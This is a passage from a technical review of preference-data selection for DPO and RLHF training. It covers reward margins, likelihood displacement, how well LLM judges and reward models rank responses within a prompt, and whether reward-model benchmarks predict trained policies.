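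Deng and colleagues tested positive, near-zero and negative margins separately. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways from three datasets. GPT-4 judged the results, and the win rates are not length-controlled.

| Pairs used for training | Reddit summaries | HH dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest explicit margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
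| Explicit margins near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Most negative explicit margins | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Pairs with near-zero implicit margins did slightly worse than random pairs on all three datasets, and pairs with very negative margins did far worse. This conflicts with Qi and colleagues' results, even though both teams used implicit margins. The difference may come from the models used to compute the margins. Deng and colleagues used a small model trained on 2,000 labels from the same dataset, so a very negative margin may well mean that the label is wrong. Qi and colleagues used a model trained on other data, so some pairs with negative margins may have correct labels that reflect something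 the model had not learned. Neither study tested this explanation.

The table also shows that a fast fall in training loss is poor evidence of good data. Guo and colleagues cite the faster fall on high-PVar prompts as support for their method, but Deng and colleagues found that loss fell about as quickly on pairs with very negative margins as on pairs with large positive ones, even though the pairs with very negative margins made the policy worse.

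### Combining the two margins

An implicit margin shows what the policy still has to learn only if it comes from the policy about to be trained. Qi and colleagues and Deng and colleagues took it from other models, which in effect served as additional reward models. Before DPO begins, the policy's own implicit margin is zero for every pair. This weakens the case for reconciling the advice by preferring pairs with a large explicit margin, as a sign of a reliable label, and a small implicit margin, as a sign that the policy has more to learn.

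Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, avoid this problem by borrowing SimPO's implicit reward, which involves no reference policy and so already differs between responses before training. Their alignment-potential metric subtracts the size of the implicit margin $h$ from the size of the explicit margin $\hat\delta$:

$$M_{AP} = |\hat\delta| - |h|.$$

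A pair scores highly if the reward model separates the responses clearly and the policy barely does. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. A signed difference would be 11.7, making the pair look extremely valuable. Because the metric subtracts absolute values, it gives 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3, so selection would probably leave the pair out. However, the metric gives an equally low value to a pair on which the reward model is right and the policy is confidently wrong, although the policy has most to learn from such a pair.

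Huang and colleagues used each rule to select 40% of the pairs in datasets built from the policies' own responses. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it, selecting pairs with large explicit margins and selecting pairs with small implicit margins each beat random selection. The combined metric did best, beating random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. These results suggest that the two pieces of advice are compatible, at least when the implicit margin comes from the policy itself.

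Most of this evidence comes from training with SimPO, whose loss contains the same implicit reward as the metric. A later experiment used both DPO and SimPO, and the advantage was smaller with DPO. Llama trained with DPO reached 42.8% with 10,000 extra pairs chosen by the metric, versus 42.7% with 10,000 extra pairs from UltraFeedback. With SimPO, the figures were 43.8% and 35.8%. The selected pairs also had newly written prompts, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

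Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between explicit and implicit margins on UltraFeedback. Many pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative explicit ones. They also looked at pairs selected from several responses for having the widest gap under one reward model, and found that a second, similarly rated reward model often gave both responses similar scores. This is expected, because the widest of many gaps tends to be one that scoring errors have exaggerated. A wide margin under a single reward model is therefore weaker evidence of a correct label than its size suggests.

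Their method, BeeS, converts each margin into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right and combines the sources:

$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}.$$

Two sources with probabilities of 0.8 give a combined probability of 0.94, while sources at 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.5. A margin at or below a chosen cut-off counts as a probability of zero, which excludes the pair unless another source gives a probability of one. The formula assumes the sources err independently, so a shared preference for long responses would make the combined probability overconfident.

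In the experiment with 2,000 pairs, BeeS scored 83.3 on summaries, 90.3 on dialogue and 91.7 on UltraFeedback. It was the only selection rule to do well on all three. BeeS reached 30.0% on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a tenth of the data, compared with 22.7% for random pairs and 28.6% for the full dataset. BeeS favours large implicit margins, while Huang and colleagues' metric favours small ones. Both can work because BeeS uses the implicit margin to check the label, and Huang and colleagues use it to measure what the policy already prefers.

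### Better winners or worse losers

Pairs with a wide reward gap usually also have a better chosen response. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the gap from the effect of the chosen response's quality in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, using UltraFeedback responses scored by a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They started from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT and averaged results over three runs per setting.

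| What changed | Average winner's score | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better winners, wide gap | −5.15 to −2.98 | 3.45 to 3.54 | 24.3 to 33.0 |
| Better winners, narrow gap | −6.59 to −3.56 | 1.49 to 1.34 | 21.3 to 28.4 |
| Wider gap, same winners | −2.98 | 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6 to 33.0 |
| Wider gap, same winners | −3.56 | 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4 to 29.2 |

Improving the quality of the chosen response raised the win rate by 7 to 9 points, while widening the gap raised it by only about 1. He et al. report a similar effect of quality. With the distribution of gaps held constant, training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 out of 9 beat training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.4 points on average.

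Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, lost 13.5 points by changing only the loser. The results probably differ partly because the responses came from different sources. Pan and colleagues' winners came from other models, some stronger than the policy, so the policy could improve by imitating them whatever the loser was. Xiao and colleagues' policy had written both responses itself, so it had less to gain from imitation, and the contrast between the two responses mattered more. Xiao and colleagues' narrowest pairs were also narrower relative to the spread of scores, with a gap of $1\sigma$ or less.

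Pan and colleagues also tested imitation directly by keeping the winners fixed and using the policy's newly written responses as losers. DPO reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the winners alone. The scores are similar because $g$ averages zero over the policy's current responses. When the weights on the pairs are nearly equal, the losers' contributions to the update cancel on average, leaving imitation of the winners.

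He and colleagues started with the same policy but got a very different result. They paired good responses from other models with poor responses that the policy had written before training. Training on these pairs lowered the policy's average score on three benchmarks from 16.9 to 15.9. When the winning response could come from either the other models or the policy, the average was 29.4. Tsai and colleagues likewise found that accepting only pairs in which the teacher's response won reduced the win rate by at least 6 points.

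Fixed losers may account for part of the damage. Once training has moved the policy $\pi_\theta$ away from its starting point $\pi_0$, the contributions of losers sampled from $\pi_0$ no longer cancel. If the pairs have equal weights and the losers are a random sample, their average contribution is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big),$$

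which pushes the policy still further from $\pi_0$. He and colleagues suggest another cause, that the policy learns to recognise which model wrote a response instead of which response is better. Both problems can occur however large the reward gap is.

### Pairs of nearly identical responses

DPO can also fail by making the winner less likely. The loss falls whenever the winner's probability rises relative to the loser's, even if both probabilities drop. Razin and colleagues call this drop in the winner's probability likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is a particular risk when the two responses are nearly identical.

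This happens, for example, in a policy with one parameter $\theta$ and three possible responses. The winner's logit is $0.9\theta$, the loser's is $\theta$, and an unrelated third response has a logit of 0. The winner and loser both have some feature, such as being detailed, but the loser has slightly more of it. The gradient of the implicit margin is proportional to $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$, so DPO lowers $\theta$.

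| | Winner | Loser | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at $\theta = 0$ | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Probability at $\theta = -10$ | 0.012% | 0.005% | 99.98% |

The winner is now 2.7 times as likely as the loser, which satisfies the loss, but the policy almost never generates either. The third response appears in no training pair and could be much worse than both. The more alike the two responses are, the further $\theta$ has to move to separate them, and the more probability shifts to other responses.

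Likelihood displacement is a different problem from unreliable labels, because it occurs even if the winner really is better. It can explain only some of the poor results for narrow pairs, because a small explicit margin doesn't mean two responses are alike. Two completely different answers can have the same score. Win rates and loss curves don't show how much it explains, because the loss falls whether or not the winner becomes more likely.

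Of these studies, Deng and colleagues' comes closest to testing the effect of very similar responses, which it represents with a "low-gap" rule. The rule selects pairs whose responses have nearly equal scores on a measure of how closely a response relates to its prompt. Training on these pairs scored 41.3 on summaries, 90.0 on dialogue and 83.6 on UltraFeedback, compared with 46.5, 84.3 and 82.9 for random pairs. The low-gap pairs did no consistent harm, but the rule can select responses that have little text in common, because two different responses can relate equally closely to a prompt.

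### Length, prompts and training settings

Reward models often give higher scores to longer responses, so wide gaps may partly reflect differences in length. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with HH-RLHF prompts and the 8-billion-parameter reward model, training on the high-PVar half gave a raw win rate 2.9 points higher than training on the low-PVar half, but the difference was only 0.1 points after length control. Across all six combinations of reward model and dataset, length control reduced the average advantage from 2.4 points to 1.5.

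Filtering pairs by score can also change which prompts remain. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that reward model scores for both winners and losers tend to rise with prompt difficulty. A rule that keeps high-scoring winners may therefore also favour harder prompts, and a better result could come from either the higher-scoring winners or the harder prompts.

The choice of prompts may also explain why He and colleagues recommend prompts with low score variance, apparently the opposite of Guo and colleagues' advice. They measured the variance of an LLM judge's scores for responses from five different models. Training on prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 scored 3.7 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than training on prompts with a variance above 3. High variance across models may mean only that some of them can't do the task, whereas PVar measures differences among one policy's responses.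 Because the scale stops at 9, low variance may also mean that every response was good, in which case the rule also selects for quality.

The best training settings can depend on the reward gap. Fan and colleagues found that datasets with wide reward gaps needed a stronger target margin than those with narrow gaps. When Deng and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, 3,000 pairs chosen by BeeS did about as well as a dataset 20 times larger. A comparison that uses the same settings for every subset may therefore partly measure how well those settings suit each subset.

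## Audits of judge and reward model scores without any training

Developers often check a judge or reward model without training anything by comparing its scores with trusted labels on a fixed set of responses. Landesberg found that an LLM judge can agree moderately well with such labels overall and still choose poorly among the responses to a single prompt. The study tested prompted judges and trained no policy, so its relevance to RLHF depends on whether reward models behave similarly. Measurements of real reward models support only some of these similarities.

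### Choosing among four responses

Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Each prompt had five responses: two from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from that model with a different system prompt, one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, and one deliberately bad response, which the main analysis leaves out. Every response had a reference label between 0 and 1, and a judge that the paper identifies as GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100.

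The judge's task was best-of-4, choosing the best of the four remaining responses to each prompt. Recovery measures how much of the possible gain its choices achieve:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{label of the judge's choice} - \text{label of a random choice}}{\text{label of the best response} - \text{label of a random choice}},$$

with each label averaged over all prompts. Random choice has a recovery of 0%, and always finding the best response has a recovery of 100%. The judge reached 21.0%, with a 95% interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. It found the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% by chance.

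These results look poor next to the judge's overall correlation of 0.47 with the labels. The within-prompt correlation was only 0.27, and it counts for little in the overall figure because most of the variation is between prompts: 74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the labels. Call these shares $B_S$ and $B_O$, and let $r_b$ be the correlation between the prompts' average scores and average labels. The overall correlation is then

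$$r = r_b\sqrt{B_S B_O} + r_w\sqrt{(1-B_S)(1-B_O)},$$

where $r_w$ is the within-prompt correlation. With Landesberg's figures, the square roots are 0.77 and 0.22. Agreement about prompts contributes 0.41 to the overall correlation, and agreement about responses contributes 0.06. A judge with the same shares but no ability to tell a prompt's responses apart would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and a judge that did this perfectly would have only 0.63.

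Developers can raise the overall correlation without improving any choices. Landesberg recalibrated five judges with increasing functions fitted to the labels. Their overall correlations rose by about 23% on average, but recovery changed by only −0.3 points. Apart from ties, an increasing function can't change which response has the highest score.

The within-prompt correlation predicts recovery much better. Suppose that scores and quality are jointly normal within each prompt. A response that scores $z$ standard deviations above its prompt's average then has an expected quality $r_w z$ standard deviations above average, so picking the highest score recovers a fraction $r_w$ of the possible gain. This formula predicts a recovery of 27% for the main judge, which is fairly close to the actual 21.0%. Landesberg also gives a table of rough thresholds, where a recovery of 25% requires a within-prompt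 correlation of only 0.17. The main result contradicts that threshold, since the judge fell short of 25% with a correlation of 0.27.

### Ties and pairwise judging

Ties explain some of the shortfall. The judge gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, whereas only 16.1% of pairs had equal labels. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the highest score, so the final choice was partly random. Among pairs with no tie in either the scores or the labels, the two agreed on the order 67.6% of the time.

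The judge used only about 20 different scores, and its scores for a given prompt bunched on a few of them. This bunching is a bigger problem than the number of levels. In Landesberg's simulation, rounding a continuous score to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, and if a judge spread its scores evenly and independently over 20 levels, only 5% of pairs would tie. Landesberg also rounded the judge's actual scores to 20 levels and saw no change, but the judge already used about 20 levels, so this doesn't show whether finer scores would help.

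A judge that gives two responses the same score can often still pick the better one when asked to compare them directly. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. The easier task and 500 pairs that included a deliberately bad response inflate these recovery figures, but both methods used the same pairs. On 3,662 pairs with tied scores but different labels, the judge nearly always picked a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

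This advantage disappeared in a stricter test, in which the judge chose among four responses and Landesberg counted the tokens used. Comparing all pairs takes six calls per prompt, while scoring each response takes four.

| Judge | Prompts | Method | Recovery | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | separate scores | 26.2% | 199,087 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | all six comparisons | 12.3% | 478,549 |
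| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | comparisons with the token budget of scoring | 14.5% | 199,087 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | separate scores | 79.8% | 180,389 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | all six comparisons | 68.6% | 370,950 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | comparisons with the token budget of scoring | 73.2% | 180,389 |

Scoring each response separately worked better than pairwise comparison for both judges and used less than half as many tokens as the full set of comparisons. But the samples are small, and four comparisons per prompt did slightly better than all six, which suggests that the differences are imprecise. The most cautious interpretation is that pairwise judging sometimes recovers lost information, but success on isolated pairs doesn't guarantee success with four candidates.

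### Other judges and other candidates

Landesberg tested five more judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

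Every judge had a higher correlation overall than within prompts. Recovery was within six points of the within-prompt correlation in all five cases, so the simple formula works well even with many ties. GPT-5.2's result shows that weak within-prompt agreement is not inherent to LLM judges.

These measures all depend on which responses the judge chooses from. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad response to each prompt, the main judge's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, even though it was no better at separating the other four responses. A developer who wants to predict how a scorer will perform in training should therefore test it on responses from the policy itself, which are usually much more alike than responses from several models.

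Only a small pilot audited scores without any training. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four responses to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The scores' correlation with the labels was 0.70 overall and 0.29 within prompts. The judge gave both responses the same score in 69.4% of pairs, and its recovery was 2.2%, hardly better than chance. However, with only 24 prompts, recovery has a standard error of nearly 20 percentage points if quality is roughly normal within prompts, so the true figure could easily be the 29% that the formula predicts.

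### Where the reference labels came from

The labels in the main study came from an earlier data release, and Landesberg doesn't say who or what made them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what looks like the same benchmark, with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five kinds of response. There, GPT-5 produced the reference labels and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano was the judge. If the labels are the same, the main result measures agreement with another language model, not with people, and GPT-5.2's high score could partly reflect its similarity to GPT-5.

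The identity of the main judge is also unclear. Landesberg names the same version of GPT-5 and gives its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) as 0, but according to Landesberg and Narayan, that model did not allow this setting. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% in the test with token counts, while the main judge recovered only 21.0% in the main study. In a separate test against labels from GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-nano had correlations of 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, close to the main judge's 0.47 and 0.27, but GPT-4.1-nano recovered only 2%. The main scores may therefore have come from GPT-4.1-nano, though neither paper confirms this. If they did, part of the apparent benefit of pairwise judging could come from using a stronger model for the comparisons.

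The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation is real regardless of who made the labels, but random error in the labels would exaggerate it. Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-5 score each response once at a temperature of 1, so some of the variation among labels for the same prompt is probably noise. If noise made up half of the 19% of label variance that lies within prompts, a judge that knew the true quality of every response would have an overall correlation of 0.95 with the labels but a within-prompt correlation of only 0.71.

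### Do reward models have the same variance structure?

Landesberg states that the study ran no RLHF and that its remarks about PPO and DPO are an analogy. Landesberg argues that if reward models also have strong prompt-level signals and weak within-prompt signals, training will suffer from the same weakness as selection.

Reward model scores vary a great deal between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this for six public reward models with seven to eight billion parameters. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings with two responses per prompt, between 34% and 64% of the variation in scores was between prompts. On the older HelpSteer dataset, the range for eighteen reward models and judges was 45% to 65%. Two Claude judges had shares similar to those of the reward models, with 46% and 50% on HelpSteer2 and 60% and 55% on HelpSteer.

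The between-prompt share of the human ratings, however, was about zero on HelpSteer2 and 26% on HelpSteer, compared with 81% for Landesberg's labels. This difference matters because the shares enter the formula for the overall correlation.

| Scores and labels | Share of scores | Share of labels | Weight on agreement about prompts | Weight on agreement within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landesberg's judge and reference labels | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
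| Skywork reward model and HelpSteer ratings | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Tulu 3 reward model and HelpSteer2 ratings | 0.64 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.60 |

The overall correlation is misleadingly high only if both the scores and the labels differ a lot between prompts. On HelpSteer2 it is misleadingly low instead, and for the Tulu 3 reward model it should be only about 60% of the within-prompt correlation. One of Landesberg's tests fits this account. On maths problems with right and wrong answers, only 30% of the label variation was between prompts, and the two correlations were much closer, at 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts.

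Modrzejewski and Radzikowski can't say why people's ratings differ so much between the two HelpSteer datasets, because the responses, the raters and the rating procedure all changed. They found that differences in reward model scores between prompts only partly reflect how well the responses answer the prompts. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, scores still clustered by original prompt, probably because responses to the same prompt resemble one another. But the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating on HelpSteer fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, from between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts.

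A large between-prompt share does little direct harm in training, because a prompt's average score affects only PPO, through errors in its critic. The share is also a poor measure of how much a policy can learn. Two reward models with shares of 30% and 90% could train the same policy with RLOO if their scores differed only by a constant for each prompt.

### How strong is the within-prompt signal?

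The analogy depends more on whether reward models are as bad as Landesberg's main judge at ranking responses to the same prompt. Available evidence suggests that many are better. In Razin and colleagues' training experiments, four public reward models ranked between 64% and 76% of on-policy pairs in the same order as the gold reward. If scores and quality are jointly normal, this corresponds to within-prompt correlations between about 0.43 and 0.73, compared with 0.27 for the judge. The gold reward was itself a reward model, so agreement with people could be lower.

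On HelpSteer, where people supplied the ratings, the most accurate reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested ordered about 75% of pairs correctly. The two Claude judges were about as accurate on pairs where their scores differed, at 75.0% and 75.8%. But they tied 36% and 27% of pairs, even though each score averaged ten separate ratings. Counting each tie as half right lowers their accuracy to about 66% and 69%.

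Reward models can also be much worse than judges. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared them on research-level mathematics in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*. Each problem had nine solutions written by language models, four of them correct, so a random choice would be right 44% of the time. Four prompted judges ranked a correct solution first in 61% to 72% of cases. Two 72-billion-parameter reward models specialised for mathematics did so in only 37% and 8%. The judges scored each solution 64 times and the reward models only once, because a reward model always gives the same solution the same score. Repeated scoring helps a judge by averaging out noise and breaking ties, but its absence can't explain why a reward model does worse than chance. The reward models must have given higher scores to something that was more common in wrong solutions.

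A developer therefore can't infer a reward model's within-prompt correlation from a judge's, in either direction, and has to measure it on the kind of prompts and responses that training will use.

### Tied scores and small gaps

Ties are much more common for prompted judges than for reward models. A reward model's last layer outputs a real number, so two different responses rarely get exactly the same score. Rounding can create some ties, because in bf16, a common 16-bit number format, the possible values between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart. A prompted judge usually writes a whole number from a short scale and often reuses the same few values.

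Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured how often judges give the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt the same score. They had 12 judges rate response pairs for 5,000 prompts, and calculated agreement with GPT-4's preferences both with and without counting ties as correct. The difference between the two figures is the share of tied pairs, which ranged from 43% to 69% on a 1-to-5 scale and from 23% to 48% on a 1-to-10 scale.

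Reducing ties did not always improve accuracy. For Llama 70B, the longer scale reduced ties from 42.5% to 27.1%, and accuracy with ties counted as half right rose from 71% to 75%. For InternLM2.5 20B, ties fell from 69.0% to 33.8% but accuracy stayed at 51%, so a policy trained on the new score differences would have learned mostly from noise.

Judges can also give the same response different scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) analyses scores from two judges that rated responses to 29 questions 50 times. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance, and noise from repeated scoring accounted for the remaining 44.7%. This split differs from Landesberg's division into between-prompt and within-prompt variation, because repeated scores of one response don't measure differences between responses. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, while the average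 gap between competing responses was 0.19 to 0.36 points. If the noise is normal and independent, a single scoring of each response puts a pair with such a gap in the right order 59% to 66% of the time. Averaging ten scorings of each response raises this to between 76% and 91%.

Exact ties are worse for training than small gaps because rescaling can't separate equal scores. It can enlarge a small gap, though it also enlarges any error in that gap. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the rubric judge gave nearly constant scores, but its output was continuous, so it probably produced small gaps rather than exact ties.

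One way to turn a tied judge into a scorer with small gaps is to use the probabilities behind its answer. If the judge would write the rating $k$ with probability $p(k)$, its probability-weighted score is

$$S = \sum_k k\,p(k).$$

A judge that gives two responses an 8 may put 90% probability on that rating for one response and split its probability between 8 and 9 for the other. Girrbach and colleagues found that scores based on these probabilities, and a variant based on the probability of answering "yes" when asked whether a response is good, generally matched or beat ordinary ratings in pairwise accuracy, with average gains of up to five points. Both methods failed with Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, because it did not follow the new prompts.

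### Selecting a response and training on all of them

Even a perfect measurement of best-of-n performance wouldn't determine how well a reward model trains a policy. Best-of-n depends only on which response scores highest, but RLOO uses every response's score, and the size of each difference affects the update. Two made-up reward models scoring the same four responses show how much the results can differ.

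| True quality | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Recovery** | **100%** | **33%** |
| **Within-prompt correlation** | **0.2** | **0.8** |

Model A ranks the best response first but the others in reverse order, while model B gets only the order of the two best responses wrong. Model A is clearly better for best-of-4, but model B is probably better for policy-gradient training because its scores have four times the covariance with true quality. Recovery and within-prompt correlation are equal in the normal model, but they can differ when a reward model makes different errors at the top and bottom of its range.

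Training can also average out a judge's independent errors, though not its systematic ones, while best-of-n makes one decision per prompt. If the errors are independent noise, a correlation of 0.27 means that training needs about 14 times as many samples as it would with perfect scores, but the average update still points in the right direction. Low recovery therefore doesn't imply that training will fail.

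Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list how adding a constant to a prompt's scores affects several uses of a reward model. The next table extends their list to cover training methods and a reward model that shrinks the gaps between scores for the same prompt.

| Use of the scores | Adding a constant to one prompt's scores | Shrinking one prompt's gaps tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | no effect | no effect |
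| Choosing winners and losers for DPO | no effect | no effect |
| RLOO | no effect | that prompt's updates shrink tenfold |
| GRPO | no effect | almost no effect |
| PPO | possible critic error | signal shrinks relative to critic error |
| Keeping the top 30% of responses across all prompts | can change the selection | can change the selection |

Landesberg's audit fits the first two uses best because they depend only on the order of the scores. It is less informative about RLOO and PPO, where training can still be slow even if the reward model has perfect recovery.

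### When prompt-level scores help

Prompt-level information is valuable for the last use in the table, filtering a large dataset. A developer has to compare responses to different prompts, so the level of each prompt's scores affects which responses are kept. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed their evaluation protocol, Poolwise, for this task. It selects a fixed share of all responses by score and measures the quality of the selected set with external labels.

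They first tested the effect of removing prompt-level information. For each HelpSteer prompt, they generated twelve new responses, scored them, and subtracted their average score from the scores of the original responses. This leaves every within-prompt ranking unchanged and resembles RLOO's baseline subtraction. The subtraction made filtering worse. With the original scores, the top 30% of responses had average human ratings between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. After the subtraction, the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models, and by 0.10 and 0.22 points for the two Claude judges. The selection had shifted from prompts with mostly good responses to prompts with mostly bad ones.

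The result was similar on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check. The share of selected responses that followed their instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. The losses were smaller on a set of news summaries, and one of the six reward models showed a slight gain that could be due to chance.

The reward model that best ranks responses within a prompt isn't always the best for filtering data. In matched training runs at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, models trained without a loss term for the prompt's average rating ranked responses slightly better than models trained with it, but selected lower-rated data. A third set of models, the control, learned shuffled averages that belonged to the wrong prompts. Models trained on the correct averages selected data rated 0.122 points higher than the control's at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.111 points higher at 1.7 billion,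 and the difference was positive for all five random seeds at both sizes. The benefit therefore came from the information in the averages and not merely from the extra loss term.

The trade-off between the two abilities is small and may not be general. Within-prompt accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on HelpSteer2 pairs, the model that learned the correct averages was better at both tasks. It ordered 68.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for the model without the averages, and selected higher-rated data.

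It also remains unknown whether the better selections lead to better policies. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained policies with DPO on data filtered by the original scores or by the scores with prompt averages subtracted. The two filtered datasets differed substantially, but both policies won only 50% to 51% of comparisons against the untrained model. The judges were too unreliable to answer the question, since they gave the same verdict in both response orders on at most 27% of prompts.

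## Do reward model benchmark scores predict the trained model?

Benchmark scores are useful for ruling out very bad reward models but of little use for choosing among decent ones. Most benchmarks measure ranking accuracy on a fixed set of prompts and responses. To test whether scores predict training results, researchers score many reward models, train a policy with each, and compare the ranking of the reward models with the ranking of the resulting policies.

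Doubts that ranking accuracy predicts policy quality go back to 2024. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* reported that more accurate reward models don't always produce better policies, and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy quality. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that reward models with quite different benchmark scores gave similar results in PPO. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, by Frick and colleagues, was more encouraging. It introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark, trained policies with DPO, and found that, of its metrics, accuracy on human preferences best predicted how those policies performed.

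### PPO results that level off

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark and compared its scores with the results of PPO training. In most of its six domains, a reward model has to rate the one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The Ties domain has several correct answers per question, and its score also depends on whether the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones.

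The researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on demonstrations, with 17 reward models. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the original model. The PPO column shows the average score on nine tasks after training, compared with 54.1 for the original model.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
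| Matched to the policy and prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Matched, but trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on a different fine-tuned model | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO score is 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 when the three deliberately bad ones are excluded. Whether the benchmark seems to predict the PPO score therefore depends almost entirely on which reward models are compared.

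Malik and colleagues also scored the same reward models on other benchmarks. The human-preference part of PPE has the highest correlation with the PPO results (0.89), in line with Frick and colleagues' finding. Without the three bad reward models, though, the correlation is negative for this benchmark too (−0.29).

The nine matched reward models' benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but the policies trained on them with PPO differ by only 1.2 points. Part of this plateau may come from reporting the best checkpoint from runs with various training settings, which hides any late decline and brings the results closer together. Training the same policy with DPO on the same preference data gave a score of 60.3, so a score near 60 may be about the best this policy can reach with this data, whichever reward model is used.

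### Reward models that don't match the policy

The reward models in the last row of the table were the best of all 17 at picking responses, but PPO with them raised the policy's score by at most 2.3 points. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should have the same lineage as the policy, which is a narrower condition than being in the same model family. The three reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu 3 and differs only in its later training. The study did not run PPO with reward models from other families, such as Qwen, because they use different tokenizers.

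The lineage effect may not be general. Shang and colleagues trained four policies with 13 public reward models, including six from the same Skywork series, four based on Qwen and two on Llama. For a Qwen policy, the Qwen-based Skywork models raised the gold reward by 2.200 to 2.214, and the Llama-based ones by 2.179 and 2.213. For a three-billion-parameter Llama policy, the gains were 0.268 to 0.281 with the Qwen-based models and 0.238 and 0.286 with the Llama-based ones. Neither policy clearly did better with reward models from its own family. These runs used RLOO, a lower learning rate and a different measure of quality, any of which could explain the disagreement. Another possible explanation, so far untested, is that a mismatch harms PPO's critic, which developers often initialise from the reward model, whereas RLOO has no critic.

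The evidence is stronger for matching RLHF prompts to the reward model's training data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Nvidia trained its models of that name, reports that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse. Nvidia therefore drew its RLHF prompts from the reward model's dataset.

### Similar benchmark scores, different policies

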